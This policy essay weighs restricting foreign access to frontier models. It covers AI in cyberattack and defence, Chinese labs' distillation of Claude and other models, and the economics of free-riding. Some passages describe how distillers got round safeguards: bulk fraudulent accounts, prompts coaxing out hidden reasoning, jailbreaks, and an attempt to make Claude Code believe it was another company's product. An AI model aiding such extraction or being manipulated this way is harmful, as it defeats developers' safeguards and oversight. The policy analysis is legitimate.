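The abilities that make a model useful to attackers also help people protect their systems. In one defensive exercise, AISI had frontier models look for weaknesses in a computing setup, and one found a five-step way for an ordinary user to reach other people's data. A routine review would probably have missed it, and finding it cost less than £150. Software makers are using AI in the same way on a far larger scale. The Linux project, whose software runs many of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month this autumn, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’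 in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

Many of these defenders are foreign. As *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes, the British government's cyber coordination centre has been exploring how to use frontier models to protect public services. If the United States barred all foreigners from its best models, it would cut off allied defenders along with hostile spies.

One concern is that attackers can adopt AI faster than defenders. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, has argued that defenders cannot yet use it as freely, and that attacks will therefore probably grow (reported in Martin (2026), *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Lohn points out that AI can help write a software patch quickly, but organisations are slow to install it because some systems are hard to restart and a faulty update can crash them. In the meantime, an attacker can study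 the patch, work out what flaw it fixes and attack everyone who hasn't installed it. AI speeds up that work too, so an American lead in finding flaws could end up helping adversaries carry out attacks.

Lohn himself says it is not yet clear who benefits more. The argument that access helps defenders supports giving early access to vetted defenders, including foreign ones, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. It gives much less support to selling the same abilities to anyone who pays.

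### Old weaknesses

Some sceptics argue that governments should worry about basic security rather than frontier models. Lohn told the commission that most major past intrusions came from poor security habits, such as default passwords and unencrypted data. Woodward and Rogoyski write that AI-run campaigns have so far exploited the same gaps, and that AI does not yet give attackers access where basic security is sound. RUSI warns that focusing on the most advanced models may distract governments from fixing these gaps. If the sceptics are right, a ministry would gain more from replacing weak passwords than from a ban on foreign use of Claude.

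However, weak systems are a reason to worry about cheap attacks. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November that the danger came from "vulnerabilities that have been tolerated for far too long", which attackers can now find and exploit on a huge scale. An organisation with poor security may have been safe because it was too small to be worth a skilled hacker's time, but it is no longer too small when an attempt costs £65.

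Good basic security may also no longer be enough. The French-speaking activist developed an attack with Claude and used it to break into at least four websites through a flaw in WordPress, a program for running websites. The flaw was previously undocumented, so the victims could not have installed a fix. The Zero Energy result also suggests that basic security may not be enough, although it comes from a simulation.

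So far, the predicted wave of attacks has not arrived. In April, Lohn called the boost to China's hacking "more hypothetical than realized". In September and again in November, Martin reported that experts had seen no rise in attacks to match the surge in newly found flaws. Horne expects a rise in the coming months, but even a sharp increase would not show that foreign access to American models caused it, because attackers can use other models.

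### Measuring a foreign state's gain

The existing figures do not measure how much a hostile state gains from access. Guru and colleagues gave each of the 832 banned accounts a risk score and found that the share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of their study to 56 percent in the second. But they acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise. The score combines how threatening the user is, how much the model contributed and how much harm could follow, so a user can score highly without having hurt anyone. They included only accounts on which Anthropic had detailed information, and they do not separate foreign states from ordinary criminals.

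A controlled trial would better measure how much access to American models helps attackers. Teams of equally skilled hackers could attack copies of the same well-defended network, some using the best American model as customers get it, some using an open-weight model, and some using ordinary tools. The difference between the first two groups' results would show what access to the American service adds. AISI's simulations don't measure this difference because they have so far tested what a model can do alone, and in the case of Zero Energy, with its safeguards off.

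Records of real operations could show whether the advantage carries over to espionage. After Anthropic banned GTG-1002, the group may have slowed down for months, which would mean Claude had helped it a great deal, or it may have been back at work within days using new accounts or another model. Records could also show whether groups with access to frontier models break into places that had previously kept them out, or only get into their usual targets faster. Intelligence agencies that follow these groups across many victims and tools can investigate this better than Anthropic, which loses sight of the groups when they leave its service.

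## The argument that rivals copy models through the API

Unlike a spy, a rival developer wants Claude's answers as training data for its own model. US officials say that six Chinese companies have trained models this way on an industrial scale since late 2024. Researchers who doubt the government's conclusions mostly accept that the copying happens, but they disagree with officials about how much of China's progress in AI it explains.

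### From prompts to a trained model

In distillation, one model, called the student, learns from the answers of another, called the teacher. A company that wants to distil Claude first chooses prompts that use the skill it wants to copy. In an example from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the user tells Claude that it is an expert data analyst and asks for insights backed by "complete and transparent reasoning". Any customer might send that prompt once, but a distiller sends tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts. Nathan Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today* that getting good prompts is now often the hardest part. Lambert works at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that trains open models and uses distillation itself.

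The company then sends the prompts and stores the answers. It also wants the reasoning behind them, which American developers hide. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it had already finished and write it out step by step. This text may differ from the hidden reasoning, but a student model can still learn from it.

*The Distillation Game* (2026) gives an idea of how much the reasoning adds. The researchers trained a small open-weight model, Llama-3.2-3B, on maths problems. With only questions and final answers, it solved 3 percent of GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. With worked reasoning from commercial Claude, GPT and Gemini models, it solved 52 to 55 percent. On MATH, a harder set, the score rose only from 11 percent to between 12 and 16 percent. Summaries of the reasoning also helped, but less than the full text. Before this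 training, the model had solved under 1 percent of GSM8K, so part of the gain may have come from learning to set out an answer at all.

Before training, the company removes duplicates, errors and refusals from the answers it has collected. It may also ask for several answers to each question and keep one. For each maths problem, *Student-in-the-Loop Chain-of-Thought Distillation via Generation-Time Selection* (2026) took several solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and kept the one that the student model could predict best, meaning the one closest to what it might have written itself. This raised the student's average score by 4 points compared with ordinary distillation from DeepSeek-R1's answers.

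In supervised fine-tuning, the student predicts the teacher's stored answers one token at a time, and the training software adjusts the student's weights to make those answers more likely. Developers usually follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts problems on its own and gets a reward when it succeeds.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, describes how a teacher model can help at other stages of training too. A company can use it to write practice tasks, clean up training data or grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. A program can check a sum, but it takes a very capable model to judge whether someone has converted a whole codebase to another programming language without breaking anything. Anthropic says DeepSeek also used Claude as a grader.

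An API is enough for all of this, because the company needs only text. In the original form of distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues described in 2015, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next token. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, also by Lambert, points out that APIs don't give customers the information needed to do that. The companies accused of copying therefore get a cruder model, which imitates the teacher's answers to the questions they asked, but they don't have to get past the security around the teacher's weights.

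### Which abilities transfer

DeepSeek published some of the clearest measurements of distillation after distilling its own R1 into smaller versions of Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the results on competition maths (AIME), the MATH set and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). Active parameters are the weights a model uses for each token.

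| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 14-billion student scores nearly as well as R1 on MATH but 12 points lower on the science questions. The smallest student's AIME score is almost two-thirds lower than R1's. Epoch AI also warns that distilled models can do well on the benchmarks their makers had in mind and worse on others. OpenAI's "mini" models, for example, often struggle with questions that require a lot of factual knowledge.

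Training one model on another's outputs transfers narrow skills best. *Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* (2026) combined five proprietary models to predict which parts of a document would hold readers' attention, then trained an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters on the combined scores for 10,000 documents. The open-weight model kept about 90 percent of the five models' combined ability at the task and matched the strongest of them, at a few hundredths of a cent per document.

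The choice of teacher also affects what a student learns. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) trained the same very small model in the same way with three different teachers. The student of a reasoning model wrote the best summaries. Another teacher's student was best at sorting texts into categories, scoring 66 against 55 and 58 for the other two. This would give a company a reason to copy from several American developers at once.

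Other experiments show limits that better training does not easily remove. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), the teacher was a system that called a model many times for each problem. No training recipe brought a student with 1.7 billion parameters up to the teacher's level, but a student with 4 billion passed it. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) found that distillation mostly made small models more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally. In all 27 comparisons, the student's success rate with one try after training was lower than its rate with many tries before training. The method in that paper compares teacher and student token by token, which API customers generally cannot do, so the result may not apply directly to the Chinese companies.

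All the student models in these experiments are much smaller than the models that compete with Claude or GPT. A larger student has more capacity to learn from a teacher, so model size should limit the companies less. But a larger student may also start with more knowledge and so gain less from the teacher.

### Anthropic's account of February 2026

The accusations go back to R1's release in January 2025. That month, David Sacks, the White House adviser who later defended the ban on Fable, said that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's model (Nolan, 2025). In February 2026, OpenAI wrote to a House committee that it had seen signs of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek" to distil American models (Defense One, 2026).

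Anthropic published the first detailed figures on 23 February. It said three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. All three targeted skills Claude was known for, such as coding, using software tools and working through long tasks. They mostly reached Claude through resellers that ran networks of accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned.

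Anthropic says it identified each company with high confidence. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and the data attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Anthropic did not publish the underlying logs. It also has an interest in the outcome, since it competes with the labs it accused and has long supported export controls. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* noted that none of the three labs had responded publicly by the time of publication.

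If the figures are right, the three companies collected very different amounts of data from Claude. Lambert considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible, enough for an experiment by a small team. For the other two companies, he estimates 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. He and his colleagues used about 20 billion tokens to fine-tune their model, Olmo 3. He thinks the Claude data could "meaningfully improve" a model's training after its first, general stage, but says that adding another model's outputs sometimes makes the model being trained worse.

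### NSTM-4 and the September advisory

On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal departments a memorandum known as NSTM-4. He wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, using tens of thousands of proxy accounts as well as jailbreaks to expose proprietary information. He named no companies. He promised that the government would help American developers defend themselves, and it has since threatened sanctions.

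According to Asia Times, Kratsios' memo said that the copies "do not replicate the full performance of the original", although they can look comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he also argued their abilities might not hold up as developers got better at stopping distillation. Lebovic replied the next day in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (2026) that the copies were no longer consistently weaker, citing the hacking abilities of the Chinese model GLM 5.1. A distilled model can surpass the original if its developer adds enough training of its own.

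In the joint advisory of 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. They called distillation the core of the companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement". For each company, they listed the American models it had used and, in most cases, the skills it sought. They said, for example, that MiniMax used Claude Code for its own software development and tried to trick it into believing it was a MiniMax product.

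The agencies were more careful about Beijing's role, writing that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) points out that this is a hedged claim about awareness, not an accusation that the government directed the campaigns.

The agencies infer that copying is the core of the strategy from the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns. This claim has less support than the claim that copying took place. The scale is evidence of how much the companies wanted the data, but not of how much the data improved their models, which also depends on what the companies already had and what they did afterwards.

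### The replies from China

None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment, but the Chinese government has rejected the accusations several times. In April, its embassy in Washington called the White House's claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*. After the September advisory, the Commerce Ministry called the charges groundless and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly in AI. The ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, the Associated Press (2026) reported.

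The fullest reply came on 27 July, after American officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3. In the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), a spokesperson said the accusations lacked evidence and ignored how little time had passed between the releases of American and Chinese frontier models. The spokesperson added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

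That last point has some basis. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines, an American developer, used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its model Inkling. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* describes distillation as a normal part of training this year's frontier models. But Moonshot publishes the weights of K2.5 and allows others to learn from it, while Anthropic and OpenAI forbid competitors to train on their models' answers. The ministry's reply shows that distillation is ordinary, which the American agencies accept, but does not address whether Chinese companies used false accounts to get the data.

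### Dates in the advisory

Some of the advisory's details cannot be right as written. The agencies say that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled 12 American models to train R1 and V3, the general-purpose model R1 is based on. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the 12 models existed.

Later versions explain part of the mismatch. DeepSeek released an updated R1 in May 2025, which the blogger thezvi called a solid upgrade in *DeepSeek-r1-0528 Did Not Have a Moment*. The update could have drawn on Claude 3.7 and that spring's previews of Gemini 2.5. Claude Sonnet 4, also on the list, came out only six days before the update. Grok 4 (July), GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 (August) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (end of September) came out too late for any version of R1.

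DeepSeek could have used these models for V3, which it was still updating in December 2025. In that case, the campaign's dates would be wrong, because a company could not have distilled GPT-5 by mid-2025. The agencies most likely merged several campaigns, and several versions of DeepSeek's models, into one entry.

The list is weakest on the first R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous. The agencies say the company wanted reasoning abilities, but the listed models that were available in time, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o, were not reasoning models. The list omits o1, OpenAI's reasoning model of late 2024. The Moonshot entry, oddly, includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that Moonshot could have run without an OpenAI account.

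These problems make the advisory a poor guide to which American model contributed to which Chinese one. DeepSeek and Moonshot may still have copied American models. Anthropic's account of DeepSeek's requests is separate evidence of copying, and the agencies may have left out classified material.

### Fable 5 and Kimi K3

The agencies also say that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which it released on 16 July. Kimi K3 launched 37 days after Fable 5, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Fable was on sale for only about 18 of those days, three in June and fifteen in July, because of the export controls.

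Moonshot could have collected plenty of data in that time. Lambert estimates that a fine-tuning set usually has around a million prompts. A network of 20,000 accounts, about the size of one that Anthropic found, could gather a million answers in 18 days if each account asked three questions a day. MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours shows that a company with its prompts ready can start almost at once.

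Using the data in time would have been much harder. Lambert describes fine-tuning as the start of a long process in which developers generate and filter more data, then run extensive reinforcement learning. He concludes that Fable "likely had no impact" as a teacher of K3, though it could help later models. Moonshot would have had to add Fable's answers in a late round of training, after most of the work on K3 was done. It could also have used Fable in the final weeks to test K3 or grade some of K3's answers.

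Both accounts could be partly true. Anthropic's records could show that Moonshot collected a great deal from Fable, but not what Moonshot did with it, and "to train" K3 might refer to updates after July. The Commerce Ministry's argument about the short interval applies only to Fable, so it does little to clear Moonshot of copying in general. The agencies say Moonshot had been distilling older Claude and GPT models since at least mid-2025, a year before K3 appeared.

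### How much copying explains

The think tank CNAS makes the best case that copying matters a great deal. It argues that the accused companies are technically skilled and face intense competition, so it would be a "remarkable strategic error" for them to put this much effort into copying if it did not help them. CNAS also quotes Chinese researchers who say their industry depends on shortcuts, and it notes that China has fewer firms that sell expert-written training data, which suggests that Chinese developers get such data from American models.

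The models' behaviour also provides some evidence. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) describes a test in which Chinese academics used jailbreaks to get models to say where they came from. Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified itself as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 said that OpenAI had created it. Lambert agrees that such errors come from training on another model's text. However, the internet is full of answers that people have copied from ChatGPT, so a model can learn to misidentify itself even if its maker never sent OpenAI a request. Cheung calls the role of distillation in China's AI industry important but "not decisive".

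Sceptics mainly argue that a developer can't use Claude's answers to replace reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. According to *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI developer Zyphra, distilled data mostly gives a model a start, and the large gains come later, from reinforcement learning. The hard part is building a wide range of tasks and reliable ways to check the results, which Chinese companies have to do themselves. DeepSeek also showed that a model can learn to reason without that start. Alongside R1, it trained a version by applying reinforcement learning directly to a model that had only been through general training, though the process was less efficient and the results were somewhat odd.

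This is a good argument that copying isn't the core of everything these companies do, but it is less convincing as proof that copying hardly matters. The general training of that DeepSeek model may have included text from American models, and a less efficient start requires more computing power, which Chinese companies lack. The author also openly says that Zyphra distils other companies' models, so it has a stake in the practice.

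Outside researchers proposed other explanations for R1's success early on. Mercer, Spillard and Martin (2025), in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*, pointed to reinforcement learning, clever engineering and a design that uses only part of the model for each token. These explanations don't rule out some distillation.

Epoch AI roughly estimates, from evidence it calls patchy, that distillation lets a company get close to the frontier across a broad range of tasks with several times less computing power. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper limit. A second piece of evidence is that people preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time.

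A saving of that size would be valuable, but it would not close the gap. Anthropic spent over ten times more on computing in 2025 than MiniMax and Z.AI combined. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by seven months on average, according to Epoch AI. Distillation may be one reason the gap is not wider. Lambert sees it as a way to buy extra computing power from American companies, which appeals to developers that have money but cannot get enough chips. He thinks it is becoming less important because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final ability.

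Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that a complete cutoff would be a temporary setback. Independent companies such as Moonshot and MiniMax would suffer most, while large firms like ByteDance have plenty of data from their own products. A domestic data industry would grow to fill the gap. This is a guess, but it fits the February figures, in which the two heaviest users of Claude were both independents.

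The agencies are therefore right that copying is deliberate and widespread, but they probably overstate its importance when they call it the core of the companies' strategy. The evidence is consistent with copying saving companies a lot of time and computing power on certain skills, especially when they are entering a field where American models are well ahead.

### Lost safeguards

Officials also worry that a copy will lack the original's safeguards. Refusals are the only safeguard that is part of the model's own behaviour, and a copy learns them only if its training data contains them. Whoever trains the copy has good reason to delete refusals from that data, since they are useless for teaching a model to code. Anthropic runs the filters and account checks itself, so the copy doesn't include them.

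Anthropic therefore thinks distilled models are unlikely to keep the protections that stop a model from helping with, for example, biological weapons or cyberattacks. Kratsios warned in NSTM-4 that distillers can also "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models, according to ASIS International.

The worry is reasonable, but there is little public evidence for it. Anthropic and Kratsios do not cite a test that compares a copied model's safeguards with the original's. The campaigns Anthropic described targeted Claude's coding and reasoning abilities, and Claude would have refused to supply much of the most dangerous material directly. The danger comes from general ability, because a model that has learned from Claude how to find bugs can look for them in someone else's software, whether or not Claude would have agreed to help.

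A Chinese developer can also train its own refusals into the student model, and may want to. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude to write harmless replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably so that its own model would steer users away from such subjects. Its safeguards would then reflect the Chinese government's priorities, which may only partly overlap with those of the US government.

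For military use, the developer's loss of control over a copied model matters more than the loss of the model's refusals. Cheung describes a paper by members of a Chinese military unit who distilled OpenAI's GPT-3.5 into smaller models that summarise computer code almost as well. GPT-3.5 is old and the task is harmless in itself, but OpenAI cannot see or stop what the unit does with the copies. The same would be true of a model the unit had trained without American help.

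### What would settle the question

The most direct test would be to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the answers from American models, and compare the results. According to CNAS, no outsider can do this because it would require the company's starting model, its private training data and the distilled data, which is spread across several American providers. The training runs alone would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers routinely check which data helps, so Moonshot or DeepSeek may have run a smaller version of this test, but neither has published one.

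Researchers could test how much access to Claude matters with a cheaper experiment, using three copies of a large open-weight model that has had only general training. One copy would learn from Claude's answers, another from the answers of the best open-weight model and the third from neither. All three would then go through the same long course of reinforcement learning. If the first copy performed much better than the others, access to Claude would matter. If the first two performed equally well, the American API would add little, because a company could get the same help from a model it can download. Lambert has found that the best teacher is often a smaller and less obvious model than the newest one, which suggests that the second result is possible. The experiments so far mostly use small student models and stop before reinforcement learning, the stage at which sceptics expect the advantage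 to fade.

The American agencies could also release more of their evidence. A list of requests, with the date of each and the model it went to, would show whether a company collected its data early enough to use in a particular release. Statements by engineers, or internal records of what went into a training run, would be better evidence, because only the Chinese companies know how much of the data they kept.

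## The argument about who pays for frontier research

American developers spend billions of dollars working out how to build better models. A rival that reproduces some of a model's abilities by asking it questions saves part of that money and can then undercut the developer on price. Economists call this free-riding. Officials in Washington worry that it will leave American developers unable to pay for their next models, and that the United States will then lose its lead in AI.

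### Fixed costs and falling prices

Much of the cost of a frontier model comes before the first sale, when the developer pays researchers, runs experiments that often fail, and trains the final model. This cost is the same whether a thousand people use the model or a hundred million. Answering each request adds a small cost for chips and electricity, and the developer has to charge enough above that to recover its initial spending.

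A rival that trains on the answers of a developer's model has less spending to recover. Lambert's upper estimate of what MiniMax and Moonshot took from Claude was 400 billion tokens, which would cost $6 million at an assumed average price of $15 per million tokens. The companies may have paid less, since the NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese companies save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. A rival still has to pay for its own chips, staff and research, but it doesn't pay for the failed experiments that led to Claude.

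Once the rival's model is nearly as good, the developer has to cut its prices or lose customers. The pressure is greatest when the rival publishes its weights, because any cloud company can then run the model and sell access to it. These sellers have no research to pay for, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of the chips and electricity. Even DeepSeek, which developed R1, charged only $2.19 per million tokens of output from it in January 2025, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, which R1 nearly matched.

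Drug companies have a similar problem, and governments give them patents to let them recover research costs before others copy their drugs. AI developers depend more on secrecy, contract terms and being first. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* calls it a novel legal question whether answers that a rival extracts from a model count as trade secrets. A developer therefore earns most of its money during its lead time, the period before rivals offer something comparable.

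American developers also built their models partly on other people's work, training them on text from the internet, usually without paying the writers. Just Security accepts that any serious case against distillation must address the charge of hypocrisy. That charge weakens the complaint that copying is unfair. It has less force against the argument about incentives, because a developer that cannot recover its costs will spend less on research whether or not it deserved the money.

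### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.6 million, the best-known figure in this debate. Many people compared it with the billions that American developers spend and asked whether China had found a much better way to build AI. The NSA, CISA and FBI call the figure misleading because it leaves out "the true cost of the data" that DeepSeek acquired through distillation.

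DeepSeek itself had pointed out a different omission in its technical report on V3, which stated that the total excluded earlier research and experiments. The company calculated the total by multiplying the hours its chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, so the figure is an estimate for one training run. It should be compared with the cost of an American model's final run, and it gives little indication of what DeepSeek spent as a company.

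The agencies' objection could refer to what DeepSeek paid for American models' answers or to the cost of the research that made those answers possible. The payments were probably small, since Anthropic counted only about 150,000 exchanges with Claude, though DeepSeek used other American models too. The free-riding argument is about the research, which cost far more but does not belong in DeepSeek's accounts because DeepSeek never paid for it.

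### What Anthropic and OpenAI spend

Anthropic has disclosed its finances because it plans to list its shares. Its revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reports an operating loss of more than $8 billion for 2025, so Anthropic spent over $12 billion that year. Its net loss was $42 billion, but $34 billion of this was an accounting charge, according to Dina's *'We must pay Google the difference'* (2026). The operating figures are therefore a better guide to whether sales cover the cost of the work.

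Anthropic had operating expenses of about $17 billion in the first half of 2026, including $8.95 billion for computing and infrastructure and $3.15 billion for staff (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). The computing figure includes the cost of answering customers as well as training and research, so it is an upper limit on what Anthropic spent on computing for new models.

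Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter, after a profit in the second. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had spent $5.0 billion on computing power under short-term deals, which cost much more than multi-year contracts, and had recorded $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations. Excluding the donation-matching charges and stock-based pay, its operating profit was about $2.5 billion, a margin of 15 percent.

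OpenAI is in a weaker position. The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, which means it spent about two dollars for every dollar it earned.

Both companies are spending on the expectation that revenue will keep growing. Anthropic has promised to pay about $895.4 billion over roughly the next two decades, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. At its third-quarter pace, it would need 13 years to earn that much revenue. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the total excludes another estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments.

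### The risk to the next model

So far, Anthropic has had no trouble raising money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. Its operations generated a net $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of 2026. Rijo gives a net revenue retention of about 900 percent, meaning that existing customers spent about nine times as much as a year earlier.

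Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That is under 4 percent of third-quarter revenue. Nolan suggests that competitors' price cuts may be the reason for the reductions, but some of those competitors are American. Mowshowitz attributes much of Anthropic's slower growth to its own less popular models and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra. A ban on foreign users would not protect Anthropic from OpenAI.

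The danger to Anthropic is a future loss of customers to cheap rivals. Usage-based sales supplied 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of the year, and much of its revenue comes from customers with no long-term commitment. Its infrastructure contracts, by contrast, can require payment for years even if it doesn't use the capacity. Franzen cites one equipment lease that will cost $125.2 billion over five years. If customers left quickly, Anthropic's income would fall long before its bills did, and investors who had expected rising profits might refuse to pay for the next model.

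The claim that free-riding will leave American research unfunded is therefore a forecast. The accounts show how this could happen, but they also show that one company's revenue grew twelvefold in a year while Chinese developers were copying its models.

### Commercial loss and national security

Companies often lose money to cheaper competitors, and governments usually allow this because customers benefit. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in July that American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that are cheaper than American ones. Officials who disagree with him have to explain why Anthropic's lost sales are a problem for the whole country.

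A government might reasonably want more frontier research than customers alone will fund. One reason is that the US government depends on private companies for the best models. Since June, Anthropic has promised to let agencies test its strongest models before a broad release. If a Chinese company led the field, American agencies would have no such warning of a new hacking ability. Customers don't pay Anthropic for this security benefit, so it has no commercial reason to count the benefit when deciding how much to spend on research. However, the government could also pay for the research directly.

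Copying also undermines export controls on chips. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis that found the United States controls about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14 percent. The controls are meant to preserve that advantage. A Chinese developer that trains on Claude's answers benefits from work done on chips it cannot legally buy.

The savings may also help the Chinese military. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, has documented dozens of military contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. These contracts show that the military wants commercial AI, but they don't show how much DeepSeek's use of American models improved the military's systems.

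### The House report on cheap Chinese models

In November 2026, two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the committees examined whether US policy does enough to keep businesses from having to choose between expensive American models and "cheap, capable China-based alternatives".

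The committees obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that these companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The committees concluded that businesses choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones. They also found that no American open-weight model could compete at the price and performance customers wanted.

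It is hard to say how much business American developers have lost. Fedasiuk (2026) writes in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that Chinese open models now handle most of the world's AI workloads. But the committees found that much of the use of these models in the United States is hard to track, since a company can download a model, rename it and build it into a product without telling anyone. Some users would also have bought nothing if their only choice had been an expensive American model.

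In the joint report, the chairmen of the Select Committee and the House Homeland Security Committee write that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses while charging prices that American developers "struggle to match". The chairmen say that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing keep these developers going. They compare this with the case of Huawei, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker. Small American carriers kept buying Huawei's cheap equipment after a congressional warning in 2012, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace equipment from Huawei and another Chinese company, ZTE.

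The chairmen expect Chinese AI to become more expensive once customers depend on it. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. But a company that has downloaded a model can usually keep running that version under its original licence.

The evidence of state support also complicates the free-riding argument. If Chinese companies lose money even with the savings from copying, copying alone cannot explain their prices. A ban on foreign use of Claude might raise their costs, but the Chinese government could cover the increase.

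In their first group of recommendations, the committees propose building an American open-weight alternative. This could reduce the dependence on China that worries them, but it would not help Anthropic or OpenAI recover their costs, because a good free American model would push down their prices just as a Chinese one does.

### A worked example

An invented example shows how lead time and foreign sales affect whether a developer recovers its costs. Suppose that a company spends $10 billion on a model. After the cost of serving customers, the model earns $1 billion a month until a rival matches it and $0.2 billion a month from then on. The company has a lead time of five months and wants its money back within 30 months. Ignoring interest, it earns:

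5 × $1 billion + 25 × $0.2 billion = $10 billion

The company just recovers its costs. Now suppose that 40 percent of its earnings come from abroad and that the government stops all foreign sales. Its monthly earnings fall to $0.6 billion before the rival catches up and $0.12 billion afterwards. With the same lead time, it earns:

5 × $0.6 billion + 25 × $0.12 billion = $6 billion

The company is $4 billion short after 30 months and would need more than 63 months to recover the full cost. Supporters of the ban would reply that it slows down the copiers and so gives the company a longer lead. If L is the lead time in months, the company recovers its costs within 30 months when:

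0.6L + 0.12 × (30 − L) = 10

0.48L = 6.4

L ≈ 13.3

The ban would have to hold rivals back by more than eight extra months just to leave the company where it started. The required lead time depends on the share of earnings that the company loses:

| Share of earnings lost | Lead time needed |
|---|---|
| None | 5.0 months |
| 2 percent | 5.3 months |
| One-third | 11.3 months |
| 40 percent | 13.3 months |

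A ban that cost the company only 2 percent of its earnings would pay for itself if it delayed rivals by about eight days.

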